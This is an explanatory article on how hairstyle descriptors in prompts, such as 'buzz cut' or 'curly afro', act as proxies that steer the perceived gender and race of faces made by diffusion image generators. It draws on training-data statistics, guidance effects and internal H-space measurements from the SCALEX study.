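# Hairstyle descriptions as carriers of gender and racial bias in AI-generated portraits

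## Hair words, image generators and proxy attributes

A text-to-image generator is a computer model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. A prompt for a portrait usually describes only a few features of the person, and the model supplies the rest, including the gender, age and race that a viewer will see in the face. Research on stereotypes in these choices has concentrated on jobs. In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 papers. Of these, 32 dealt with gender, and 23 of those 32 dealt with occupations. Hair is not one of the categories they use to sort the research.

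The prompt "a portrait of a person with a curly afro" names neither a race nor a gender, but it still narrows the range of faces likely to appear. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) ranked hair captions by how close they lay to "African" inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022. The closest was a caption describing a curly afro.

A hairstyle descriptor is a word or phrase in a prompt, such as "curly afro", that describes hair, facial hair or grooming without naming a gender, race or other group. A generator's demographic default is the gender, race or age it tends to depict when the prompt doesn't specify one. A generated person has no true gender or race, so researchers can only record perceived gender and perceived race, the group to which a viewer or an automatic classifier assigns the face. Most researchers record gender as one of two values. Only six of the 36 papers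 that Wan and colleagues reviewed went beyond that.

### How a diffusion generator makes a face

Most leading generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Current ones have three main parts, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical set: an encoder that reads the prompt, an autoencoder that compresses and restores pictures, and a large network that removes the noise.

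The denoising network learns from pictures with captions. In flow matching, now the most common training method, the computer blends a training picture *x* with random noise *n* in a random proportion *t*, giving (1 − *t*)*x* + *tn*. The network receives the blend and the caption and predicts *n* − *x*, the direction from the picture to the noise. The training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of that prediction over many millions of pictures. This objective does not separate the hair from the face beneath it, because both are parts of the picture that went with the caption.

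Generation runs the process backwards, starting with the text encoder, which converts the prompt into lists of numbers, roughly one for each word or word fragment. Early models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 used the encoder from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) recount in *i1* that later generators moved to a language model called T5, and that the newest often use general-purpose language or vision-language models. Each of these encoders brings associations from its own earlier training before the denoising network has drawn anything.

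Next, the computer fills a grid with random numbers, or noise. The grid is smaller than the final picture because the generator works in the autoencoder's compressed space. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side sixteenfold, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64. A number called the seed determines the noise. With the same seed, prompt and settings, a generator will normally return the same picture, so an experimenter can change one hair word in the prompt while keeping everything else the same.

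The network then takes the noisy grid and the encoded prompt and predicts the direction of the noise, and the computer moves the grid a small distance the other way. This is repeated many times; the baseline model in the i1 experiments took 250 steps. Broad features such as the position of the head, the outline of the hair, and the overall light and colour tend to settle early, while fine details such as single strands tend to settle late. The silhouette of an afro therefore forms together with the rough shape and tone of the face.

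Most generators also strengthen the influence of the text, with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the computer exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without text + *w* × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

The i1 baseline used *w* = 12. Guidance multiplies everything that the words "curly afro" change in the prediction, so if they shift the skin tone as well as the hair, it amplifies both changes. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the grid into a full picture.

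These newer systems do their denoising with a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its relatives use an older design, the U-Net, which compresses the picture to a narrow middle layer and then expands it again. Much of the direct evidence on hair comes from U-Net models, so it may not apply to the newer systems.

### What the prompt leaves out

A photorealistic colour portrait has to show a skin tone even if the prompt doesn't mention one. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) illustrates the problem with the prompt "A robot and its pet in a tree", which leaves open the kind of pet, the viewpoint and the visual style, all of which an image has to settle. Researchers are still working out how models fill in such details. For *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), a language model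 wrote prompts that omitted attributes such as gender, age, ethnicity and hair colour, so that researchers could study how a diffusion model fills them in.

Image generators can produce stereotyped faces even when the prompt doesn't name a demographic group. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) put ten common descriptors, such as "an attractive person", into the template "A photo of the face of…" and generated 100 images for each with Stable Diffusion. The descriptors seemed neutral, but the faces had stereotyped features of particular groups. Much smaller cues can also affect the gender of the figures. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) searched for biasing prompts and found scenes in which "pink", "child" and the activity of reading produced female figures, while a person playing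 music was mostly shown as male. These examples were selected from a search for bias, so they show that such words exist but not how common they are.

Many current systems also fill gaps before any drawing begins, when a language model expands the user's short prompt into a long one. Zeng and colleagues, the i1 team, showed why developers do this. A version of their model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on a benchmark of short prompts, and 0.73 after a language model rewrote those prompts as descriptive paragraphs. They instructed the rewriter to keep every item in the original prompt and did not mention people's gender or race. If a rewriter turns "a person with a bun" into "a young woman with a bun", it sets the gender before the image model starts, and someone who sees only the short prompt and the finished picture cannot tell which model was responsible.

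### Proxy attributes

The concept of a proxy attribute comes from research on discrimination in lending, hiring and similar decisions. A proxy attribute is a feature that is not itself a protected characteristic but correlates with one and can stand in for it. The usual example is the postcode. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a lender's system that has no data on skin colour but uses postcodes to predict default, because people from one postcode often failed to repay. If postcode correlates with racial origin, the system can treat racial groups differently without any record of race. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) explains that a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity where neighbourhoods are ethnically segregated; it would be a much weaker proxy in a well-mixed city.

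In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use. Proxy capacity is how accurately one could infer the protected trait from a feature. Proxy use is whether the feature actually helps produce the system's output. Almost every feature has a little proxy capacity, so an auditor has to concentrate on the strong proxies.

Both notions apply to hair. The capacity of "buzz cut" is how well one could guess a person's gender or race from those words alone. Whether a generator uses the words as a proxy is a causal question of whether the face changes when only the hair words change. Tschantz distinguishes observing that a feature has some value from intervening to set it, and intervening is easy with an image generator. An experimenter runs "a person with a buzz cut" and "a person with a bob" from the same set of seeds and compares the faces. The prompts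 say "person" because "a Black man with a buzz cut" already specifies race and gender, leaving the hair words little to stand in for.

A loan applicant has a race before the system runs, and the question is whether it affects the score. A generated person, however, has no race until the picture exists, because the perceived group is part of the output. A hair word therefore acts as a proxy by helping to produce the group rather than by revealing it.

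### Three kinds of hair descriptor

Hairstyle descriptors differ in what connects them to a group, and that affects what one should expect from a generator.

Some hair terms, such as "full beard" and "male-pattern baldness", describe traits that depend heavily on male sex hormones. These traits are far more common in men, though some women grow beards and women lose hair too. The word "bald" is broader, since it also fits a shaved head or hair loss from illness.

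Other hairstyle words depend on hair texture. An afro needs textured hair, meaning curly, coily or kinky hair, and locs and many kinds of braid are best suited to it. A typing system popular in the Black hair community runs from type 1 (straight) through type 2 (wavy) and type 3 (curly) to type 4 (kinky). According to *Developing Best Practices for Inclusion in fNIRS Research*, most Black people have type 3 or 4 hair, but people of all races can have curly hair. "Afro" can therefore serve as a proxy for race, though it is far from a synonym.

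The biology supports that reading. *Evolution of long scalp hair in humans* cites a comparison of 2,249 young adults of 24 ancestral origins, in which curliness and other hair traits varied continuously and the groups overlapped heavily. In *High-throughput phenotyping methods for quantifying hair fiber morphology*, Lasisi, Zaidi and colleagues (2021) measured hair curvature and skin pigment in 140 people of mixed African and European ancestry. Darker skin went with curlier hair, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for each person's share of African ancestry. A sample of 140 is too small to rule out a weak link, but the result suggests that the two traits occur together because of where people's ancestors lived, and that the same genes need not produce both. Light skin with tightly coiled hair is an ordinary combination in a mixed population.

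Lasisi and colleagues also object that racial hair types are circular, because "African hair" is defined as the hair that Africans have. Dermatologists have begun to drop the label. In *Afro-textured hair care*, Humphrey, Harding and colleagues (2026) call the broad category antiquated and define Afro-textured hair by the properties of the fibre, whatever the person's race or region.

The remaining descriptors are linked to gender or race mainly by custom. Anyone with hair can get a buzz cut (clipped very short all over), a bob (cut level above the shoulders), a bun or a green dye job. Their associations with men, women or particular groups come from fashion and change with it. The pompadour, for example, is named after an eighteenth-century Frenchwoman, but by the 1950s it was a look for male rock-and-roll singers. A generator that gives nearly every buzz cut to a man is reproducing a custom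 found in its training images, whereas giving nearly every beard to a man also reflects a biological difference.

Many styles belong to more than one kind. Cornrows are a technique that works on several textures, but they come from African braiding traditions and remain most common among people of African descent. They are also a protective style, one that shields textured hair from damage. Humphrey and colleagues note that braids, cornrows and twists reduce friction between strands and hold in moisture. Schools and employers have excluded people for wearing several of these styles, so some US states now protect them by law. The table covers the styles with the least self-explanatory names.

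| Style | What it looks like | Main tie to a group |
|---|---|---|
| Afro | Unstraightened, tightly curled hair, grown out and combed into a rounded shape | Texture |
| Locs (dreadlocks) | Separate rope-like lengths of interlocked hair | Texture, partly custom; straighter hair can lock too |
| Box braids | Individual hanging braids with square partings between them, often with added synthetic hair | Texture and custom |
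| Cornrows | Narrow braids worked tight against the scalp in raised rows | Texture and custom |
| Bantu knots | Small sections of hair, each twisted and coiled into a knot on the scalp | Texture and custom |
| Fade | Sides and back that shorten gradually, sometimes down to bare skin | Custom |
| Undercut | Short or shaved sides and back under a clearly longer top | Custom |

### Three separate questions

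Studies of hair in generated portraits ask different things, and their results are easy to confuse.

An experimenter can test how an image generator responds to a hair word by entering a prompt such as "a person with locs" and recording the perceived gender and race of the people in the images.

When a prompt names a group but doesn't specify hair, the group word can also influence the hair that the generator depicts. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) found that Stable Diffusion depicted nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards. They treat this as a case of homogenization, the depiction of a group's members as more alike than they are.

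Answering one question does not answer the other. A generator could put every afro on a Black person, which would make "afro" a strong proxy for race, and still give straight hair to most of the Black women it draws. Textured hair would then be scarce in portraits of the people most likely to have it.

Finally, a generator may draw the requested hair incorrectly. A prompt for Bantu knots may return two large buns, and one for cornrows may return loose plaits. Such errors show that the model draws a particular style poorly, and they can occur on a face of any race. They also interfere with the other measurements. If a model responds to "a person with cornrows" with a white woman in loose plaits, counting faces by race would make the link between cornrows and race look weak, even though the picture contains no cornrows.

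## How a correlation in training images becomes a default face

If a diffusion generator had learned its training data perfectly and ran without guidance, the prompt "a person with a buzz cut" would produce men as often as men appear in the training pictures with that caption. This follows from the training objective, which is to minimize squared error. The error is smallest when the network's prediction, at every level of noise, is the average of all the training pictures that could lie beneath the noise, each weighted by how probable it is given the caption. Pictures built step by step from those averages occur in the same proportions as in the data. The default face for a hair word therefore initially depends on how often different groups of people appear in pictures captioned with that word.

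### From a hairstyle to a group

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(group | hair) = P(hair | group) × P(group) / P(hair)

A group's share of the people pictured with a hairstyle equals the share of the group that wears the style, multiplied by the group's share of everyone pictured, and divided by the share of everyone pictured that wears the style.

Take an invented dataset of 100,000 men and 100,000 women, in which 30% of the men and 2% of the women have buzz cuts. That makes 30,000 men and 2,000 women, or 16% of everyone, and

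P(man | buzz cut) = 0.30 × 0.50 / 0.16 = 0.94

Almost everyone with a buzz cut in this dataset is a man, although 70% of the men wear their hair some other way. If a generator reproduced these proportions, a user who made four pictures of "a person with a buzz cut" would get four men 77% of the time.

Writing the rule in odds separates two causes:

odds of a man, given the hair = odds of a man overall × P(hair | man) / P(hair | woman)

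In the example, this is 1 × 15, or 15 to 1. The first factor depends on who is in the dataset, and the second depends on who wears the style.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) estimated the first factor for a real collection. LAION is a family of public datasets of captioned web pictures, one of which was used to train the early Stable Diffusion models. They ran a classifier on about 200 million people detected in the 400-million-picture version. It labelled 42% of them as men and 35% as women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. With those shares, the odds in the invented buzz-cut example would rise from 15 to 1 to 18 to 1.

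The imbalance by race is larger. The classifier could not assign a race or ethnicity to more than half of the people. Among the rest, White was the largest group, at about 28% of all detections, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black. If Black and White people in the pictures wore bobs equally often, the bob would not be a proxy for race, but a perfect copy of the data would still show four White people with bobs for every Black one. Afros are different because Black people wear them much more often than White people do. Suppose, again with invented rates, that 20% of the Black people and 0.5% of the White people had one. That 40-fold difference would outweigh the four-to-one imbalance and leave ten Black people with afros for every White one, so the afro would be a strong proxy for a group that the dataset seldom shows.

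### Hair and gender in a labelled dataset

Web captions rarely describe hair consistently, so the second factor is easier to see in CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, including "male" and several for hair. Researchers mostly use it to train and test classifiers. It is much smaller than LAION, and celebrities groom themselves more than most people do, so its numbers illustrate how strong such correlations can get but can't be used to estimate what a commercial generator learned.

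Blond hair is the best-studied case. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,387 blond men among the 162,770 training images. *ExMap* (2024) gives the full breakdown, adding 22,880 blond women, 71,629 other women and 66,874 other men. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, a ratio of 12 to 1, and women outnumber men by 1.4 to 1. Together, these ratios give 16.5 blond women for every blond man, so 94% of the 24,267 blond images show women. The match with the invented buzz cut example is a coincidence, but it shows that the invented rates were not unrealistic.

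For other hair labels, *SwordBench* (2026), a test suite for methods that steer image models, reports how often each one coincides with "male".

| CelebA label | Training images | Also labelled male |
|---|---|---|
| Moustache | 6,642 | 99.96% |
| Goatee | 10,337 | 99.90% |
| Sideburns | 9,156 | 99.90% |
| Bald | 3,713 | 99.63% |
| Grey hair | 6,896 | 85.13% |
| Blond hair | 24,267 | 5.7% |
| All images | 162,770 | 41.9% |

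Biology explains many of the correlations at the top of the table, but not the one for grey hair, since women go grey too. The most likely explanations for that one are hair dye and a shortage of older women among photographed celebrities, but a model trained on the pictures cannot detect either cause from them.

Hair features also correlate with one another. In *Decompose-and-Compose*, Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) counted wavy hair in 13,889 of the 29,983 blond images in the whole CelebA dataset (46.3%) and in 50,855 of the other 172,616 (29.5%). CelebA has no label for hair length, but after looking through the pictures they judged that short hair goes more often with darker colours. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, likewise describe most of the blond people as women with long hair. Training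 on pictures like these would give a generator little basis for separating the word "blond" from the other features, so it might produce long, wavy hair and a woman's face along with the colour.

Neural networks do pick up on features that tend to occur together. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image classifier to sort CelebA faces into blond and dark-haired. It classified 94.8% of new pictures correctly overall, but only 41.1% of those in its worst group, blond men (about 74 of the 180 in the test set). On the training pictures, accuracy was at least 99.9% in every group, which suggests that the network had memorized the blond men in the training set and classified new ones largely by gender. A classifier works in the opposite direction from a generator, from picture to label, but both must separate features that nearly always occur together.

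### What captions leave out

A text-to-image model learns a hair word only from the pictures whose captions use it, and people tend to mention what strikes them as unusual. If captions in the invented dataset mention the buzz cut for 20% of the men who have one and 60% of the women who do, the word appears with 6,000 men and 1,200 women, and the men's share falls from 94% to 83%. In this case selective captioning weakens the association. If a developer replaced the web captions with ones from a program that describes everybody's hair, as many developers now do, the share would return to 94%.

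Captions also mention gender selectively, and this has the opposite effect. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined LAION captions for 62 occupations. Captions stated the person's gender for 68% of pictures of female mechanics, but only 30% of pictures of male ones. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent for haircuts. If the mechanics' rates applied to the buzz cuts in the invented example, 4,200 men and 384 women would have captions that mention the cut without giving a gender, making that group 92% male. A prompt such as "a person with a buzz cut" resembles these captions more than it resembles "a woman with a buzz cut", so the generator's default could be closer to 92% male than to 83%.

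An auditor could mistake that result for bias amplification, in which a generator exaggerates a bias in its training data. The generator draws men 92% of the time, which is more often than men appear among all the captioned buzz cuts. But it matches the share of men among the images whose captions resemble the prompt, so it has copied the data.

Seshadri and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch explained most of the apparent amplification of gender stereotypes about jobs. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 500 pictures from each of four prompts per occupation, and CLIP to classify the faces by perceived gender. They measured amplification as how much further the generated pictures were from an even gender split than the training pictures, leaving out occupations that leaned towards men in one set and women in the other. Amplification averaged 12.57 percentage points when they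 used every training caption that mentioned the job. Dropping captions that stated a gender reduced it to 8.66, and also limiting the comparison to the captions worded most like the prompts reduced it to 4.35.

Finally, they used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to only 0.68 points. That figure slightly understates the problem, because many of those captions state the gender outright. For the captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points.

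Amplification stayed unusually high for one of the four prompts. After both corrections to the choice of captions, 8.72 points remained with "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]", compared with 1.11 with "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]". The researchers could not fully explain the difference. The portrait result matters for hair because people who describe a hairstyle to an image generator often ask for a portrait.

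Girrbach and colleagues tested the link between data and output on far more words. For each of a few thousand social categories, mostly roles and occupations, they computed the share of women in LAION-400M pictures whose captions used the word. They also generated 100 pictures per category with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, using the prompt "A picture of a…", and kept only those showing one person with a recognizable gender. In a linear fit, the share of women in the LAION-400M pictures accounted for 64% of the variation in the share of women in the generated pictures for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. For versions of CLIP trained directly on LAION-400M, the figure was mostly between 57% and 71%, depending on the test pictures.

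This strongly supports the idea that caption counts determine the default gender, at least for common words, but about a third of the variation remains unexplained. Some of it could come from indirect associations. For example, a hair word may seldom appear beside "woman" but often beside "bridal", which often appears beside "woman". The same test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. We therefore still lack a comparable measurement of the link between caption counts and the perceived race of a generated face, which matters most for afros, locs and braids.

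### Guidance and sampling

Copying the data would give the invented buzz cut a 94% male default. The settings used to generate a picture can push it higher. Classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence, is the most obvious candidate. In terms of probability, guidance of strength *w* aims to produce pictures in proportion to

P(picture) × P(caption | picture)^*w*

A strength of 1 means no extra push. Now suppose that this exponent acted on men and women as whole groups. The odds would become

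odds of a man overall × (P(hair | man) / P(hair | woman))^*w*

With equal numbers of men and women and *w* = 2, the odds that a picture shows a man rise from 15:1 to 225:1. This is the same as squaring 94% and 6% and rescaling them to add up to 100%, which makes the men's share 99.6%. Someone generating four pictures would see four men 98% of the time, and could reasonably conclude that the model never draws a woman with a buzz cut.

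The formula exaggerates the imbalance at ordinary settings. With the *w* of 12 used for the i1 baseline, it would predict about 130 trillion men to every woman. A finished picture of a woman with a buzz cut fits the caption just as well as one of a man, so raising P(caption | picture) to a power should favour neither. Early in the process, though, the canvas is mostly noise and the hair has no clear outline. A faintly masculine face is then a sign that the picture will show a buzz cut, so guidance strengthens the masculine features too. This would explain why guidance can amplify a correlation without reaching the odds the formula predicts.

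In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) tested how guidance and other sampling settings affect bias without changing the trained model. They trained small diffusion models on data with a known bias. In one dataset of faces, most of the "young" people were women and most of the "old" people were men. Another dataset contained handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with each digit usually on its own colour. They then counted how many generated pictures followed the pattern. For the faces, they used a vision-language model to judge whether each person was male.

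Bias rose with guidance in both the face and digit datasets. With low guidance and few denoising steps, the models followed the pattern less often than their training data did, and with high guidance they followed it more often. For the faces, it is unclear exactly where the models began to amplify the bias, because the share of training pictures that fit the pattern is given as 95% in the dataset description and 99.5% in the guidance results. A generator that produced 97% would be amplifying the bias relative to the first figure and reducing it relative to the second. The digit data has no such discrepancy and shows the same trend when two digits are paired with two colours. With ten colours the test broke down, because strong guidance pushed the backgrounds towards the most saturated colours and the digit paired with grey lost its grey background.

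The researchers also tried a full-sized generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". They varied the number of steps and the amount of random noise added along the way, but not the guidance. As the number of steps rose from 6 to 250, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, and the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. Each figure rests on hundreds or thousands of pictures. The bias therefore changes with the settings, but the result cannot show whether the model amplifies it, because nobody knows the right baseline for lawyers in the training data.

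Their explanation is that taking a few large steps causes numerical errors early on, which push some pictures off the usual path and towards rarer outcomes, while later steps repair the image. They had expected extra random noise to have a similar effect, but in the digit models more noise went with more bias. They suggest that most paths lead to typical pictures, so a random jump between paths usually lands on a typical one. The noise mattered only during a middle stretch of the process, when the background colour was being decided, and the colour was often predictable while the digit was still very blurred. If faces behave the same way, gender may be settled before the haircut is clearly visible, but the researchers did not repeat that part of the experiment on faces.

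Users can partly reduce amplification without retraining the model. In the lawyer test, a score for picture quality levelled off while the share of men was still rising, so a user could stop at fewer steps and lose little quality. Roos and colleagues conclude that changing the settings cannot remove the bias entirely. Even the best setting they tried for lawyers gave about 19 men for every woman.

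More recent work confirms that guidance matters in larger models. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) examined generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance strengths. With FLUX.2, which Black Forest Labs launched in late 2025, changing only the guidance strength shifted the share of women in an average occupation by 15.9 percentage points. A modified form of guidance reduced this shift to 8.4 points. Most of the change occurred at low strengths, so raising an already high setting may have little visible effect. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that a correction that works at one strength may fail at another. An audit of a hair prompt is therefore hard to compare with others if it omits the guidance setting.

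### How much carries over to commercial generators

These experiments needed access that the makers of closed commercial generators do not give. Researchers need the training pictures and captions to compare them with a model's output, and they can do this with LAION because it is public. They also need a model they can run themselves to vary guidance or the number of steps. FLUX.2 comes closest to a current commercial system, since Black Forest Labs sells access to some versions and offers others for download, but the evidence on it is about jobs rather than hairstyles.

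An outsider can enter "a person with a buzz cut" into a closed generator many times and count how often each kind of face appears. A lopsided count shows that the generator has a default, but not whether the cause is the training pictures, their captions, the guidance, later training on human preferences, or a language model that rewrote the prompt. For closed generators, the path from data to face described here is an inference from open models. This inference is reasonable because Bayes' rule holds for any dataset and most leading generators are diffusion models trained on captioned pictures. The size of each effect is unknown.

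Applying these findings to hair requires a second inference, because the tests of captions, guidance and sampling used mainly occupations, along with age groups and coloured digits. A buzz cut is visible in the picture, whereas an image has to suggest that someone is a lawyer through a suit, an office or the kind of person shown. A model may therefore rely less on gender to convey "buzz cut" than to convey "lawyer". Running hair prompts at several guidance strengths would show whether it does, and would take little compute on an open model.

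### Why deleting the group words is not enough

A tempting remedy is to strip words for gender and race from the training captions, so that the model never reads "man" beside "buzz cut". The law of total probability shows what this would do. It splits the men's share of captioned buzz cuts into two parts, according to whether the caption names a gender:

P(man | cut) = P(man | cut, named) × P(named | cut) + P(man | cut, not named) × P(not named | cut)

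In the invented dataset, 2,616 of the 7,200 captions that mention a buzz cut also name a gender, and 69% of those people are men. The other 4,584 captions name none, and 92% of those people are men. The sum is

0.69 × 0.36 + 0.92 × 0.64 = 0.83

Deleting the gender words gives all 7,200 pictures a neutral caption. The default for "a person with a buzz cut" then falls from 92% male to 83%, because the pictures that used to be captioned as women now have neutral captions too. Deleting words cannot lower the figure further. Five out of six of the pictures still show a man, so the hair word is associated with men even without a gender word in the caption.

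The same holds for race. If a developer deleted "Black" from every caption, the word "afro" would still appear mainly with pictures of Black people, so the model would learn to associate the word with their appearance.

Deleting gender words from users' prompts is worse. It would leave "a person with a buzz cut" unchanged and remove "woman" from "a woman with a buzz cut", so the model would fall back on its default gender. Users would lose a correction that works well. When Seshadri and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with training captions that named a gender, the gender in the generated pictures matched the training pictures 98.41% of the time.

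To keep hairstyle descriptions from introducing gender and racial bias, a developer can change how likely the model is to depict a particular gender or race for a given hairstyle. This can be done by changing the training images, as rebalancing methods do, or by intervening during image generation. Deleting hairstyle words from prompts, along with gender and race words, would also work, but users could then no longer request a specific hairstyle, such as a buzz cut.

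## Measurements inside Stable Diffusion: which hair descriptions lie closest to which groups

A few researchers have measured a generator's associations inside the network while it works on a picture, instead of inferring them from training captions or finished pictures. The most direct such study of hair is SCALEX, published in November 2025. Zeng and colleagues, a different team from the one behind i1, used it to rank 20 descriptions of hair by how close they lay to men, women and Africans inside Stable Diffusion 1.5.

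### From a caption to a point in H-space

The narrow middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net holds 81,920 numbers, arranged in an 8-by-8 grid with 1,280 numbers in each square. Researchers call the space of all possible values of these numbers H-space, and each set of values is a point, or vector, in it. H-space is useful because its directions often match visible features. In 2022, Kwon, Jeong and Uh found that adding the same small vector at this layer changes the picture in a consistent way at any denoising step.

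A measurement taken during ordinary generation is harder to interpret because it depends on the step at which it is taken. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by using a latent consistency model, a version of the generator trained to predict the finished picture from noise in one step. They ran that step for each prompt and kept only the vector from the middle layer. Because the model is predicting a finished picture, this vector should combine information that normally emerges over many steps. Averaging the vectors over seeds reduces the effect of occasional features, such as an unusual background.

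One test checked whether the vectors also apply to the ordinary generator, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adding the difference between the one-step version's male and female vectors inside this model changed the gender of the people in the pictures, as expected.

ChatGPT (GPT-4o) wrote 20 hair descriptions that mention no gender or race, ranging from a messy bob to a "curly afro, with tightly coiled hair forming a rounded shape". Each completes the phrase "A photo portrait of a person with…". For comparison, the researchers also recorded vectors for "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman".

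### From distances to scores

SCALEX compares two vectors, *a* and *b*, by the angle between them:

cosine distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The gender score of a hair caption is

distance to "woman" − distance to "man"

A positive score therefore means that the caption lies closer to the man, and a negative score that it lies closer to the woman.

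A toy example with two numbers per vector instead of 81,920 shows the arithmetic. Suppose the caption's vector is (3, 4), the man's is (4, 3) and the woman's is (0, 5). All three have length 5. The caption's distance to the man is 1 − (12 + 12)/25 = 0.04, and its distance to the woman is 1 − (0 + 20)/25 = 0.20. The score is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16, so the caption is closer to the man.

If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the same score equals *c* · (*m* − *w*), where *c*, *m* and *w* are the vectors for the caption, the man and the woman. This is the caption's position along a line running from woman to man. Zeng and colleagues also edited pictures by moving along this line in the other direction. Adding the woman's vector and subtracting the man's turned a king, a farmer and a scientist into women. The line can therefore be used to change who appears in a picture, as well as to summarize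 statistics.

With several racial groups, a caption's score for one group is its distance to that group minus its average distance to the others. The signs are the reverse of those in the gender score, so a negative number means the caption is relatively close to the named group. Raw distances would be misleading because some captions are far from every group. For example, a caption that happened to produce a black-and-white picture would be far from every colour portrait. Subtracting the average removes that shared distance.

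A negative score means that a caption lies closer to a group than to the other groups on average, but one of those other groups may still be closer. Suppose a buzz-cut caption lies 0.50 from "African" and 0.45, 0.80 and 0.82 from three other groups. These distances are invented, but they produce a score close to the published one. The other three distances average 0.69, so the score for "African" is 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, even though the group at 0.45 is closer to the caption.

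The paper defines this average in two ways. Its general formula includes the named group, while its description of the hair results averages only the other groups. In the example, the general formula gives −0.14 instead of −0.19. With a fixed set of groups, the two versions differ by a constant factor, so the captions rank in the same order under both.

### The published hair scores

| Hair caption, shortened | Comparison | Score | Closer to |
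|---|---|---|---|
| Bald head with a well-groomed beard | Woman minus man | 0.201 | Man |
| Slicked-back, gelled hair with a sharp undercut | Woman minus man | 0.119 | Man |
| Shoulder-length hair with soft curls and subtle highlights | Woman minus man | −0.208 | Woman |
| Curly afro, tightly coiled | African minus other races | −0.231 | African |
| Buzz cut, clean-shaven, with a well-defined jawline | African minus other races | −0.190 | African |
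| Long, thick dreadlocks, half tied up | African minus other races | −0.187 | African |
| Long, wavy hair fading from dark brown to light blonde | African minus other races | 0.269 | Other races |

Most of these results fit the correlations in labelled photographs. Almost everyone with a goatee or moustache in CelebA is male, and the caption that mentions a beard has the highest male score. Afro and dreadlocks both lie near "African", and the caption furthest from it combines wavy hair with blonde ends.

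The table contains every hair score that Zeng and colleagues published, all from the ends of the two rankings. Ranking 20 captions for gender and again for "African" would give 40 scores, so 33 are missing, including the gender scores for the chin-length bob, the pixie cut, the high bun, the messy topknot and the crop with faded sides. These styles are linked to men or women mainly by custom, so their scores would be better evidence of learned convention than the score for a beard.

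Instead of the missing gender scores, the paper gives a summary that ChatGPT wrote from the ranking after the man and woman were relabelled as Person A and Person B. The summary assigns bald heads, buzz cuts, slicked-back hair and short, simple cuts to the man (Person A), and longer hair, more intricate styling, highlights and "textured and curly hair" to the woman (Person B). The neutral labels do little to hide gender, because a language model can guess that the person with the beard is a man and fill in the rest from its own stereotypes. The summary suggests where the middle of the ranking falls, but the scores would be much better evidence.

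The captions also include only two hairstyles closely tied to people of African descent, the afro and dreadlocks. Their only braided style is a single thick braid over the shoulder, and they include no cornrows, box braids, twists or Bantu knots.

### Do the distances predict the pictures?

To test whether distances in H-space affect the finished picture, Zeng and colleagues generated images from the gender-neutral portrait captions and used CLIP to classify each one as a man or a woman. Captions closer to "woman" in H-space produced a larger share of pictures classified as women. They call the correlation strong but plot it without giving a coefficient.

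They also checked CLIP against 1,800 images from their experiments that people had labelled by hand. It was right 96% of the time, which leaves about 72 errors. That is accurate enough to support the overall trend, but it is weaker evidence for any single hairstyle, because a classifier may rely on hair to judge gender, and the errors could be concentrated among bald women and long-haired men.

The paper's results for ten occupations give a better idea of how closely distance follows output. For each occupation, the researchers compared a neutral prompt, such as one about a doctor, with the same prompt about a female doctor and a male doctor.

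| Occupation, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Distance to female minus distance to male | Pictures classified as women |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2% |

The two columns are strongly correlated across all ten occupations (about −0.86), but individual occupations can be out of order. Doctors have a more male score than chefs, yet the generator drew women almost four times as often for doctors as for chefs. A difference of a few hundredths between two hair captions may therefore not appear in the pictures.

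The hair scores are several times larger than the occupation scores, but this doesn't mean that hair carries more gender bias. In the occupation test, all three prompts describe the same job and scene. A hair caption and a plain portrait of a man differ in much more than gender, so distances in the hair test can vary more.

The researchers repeated the occupation test on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger U-Net model from 2023. The share of women fell in eight of the ten occupations and rose by five points or less in the other two, teachers and engineers.

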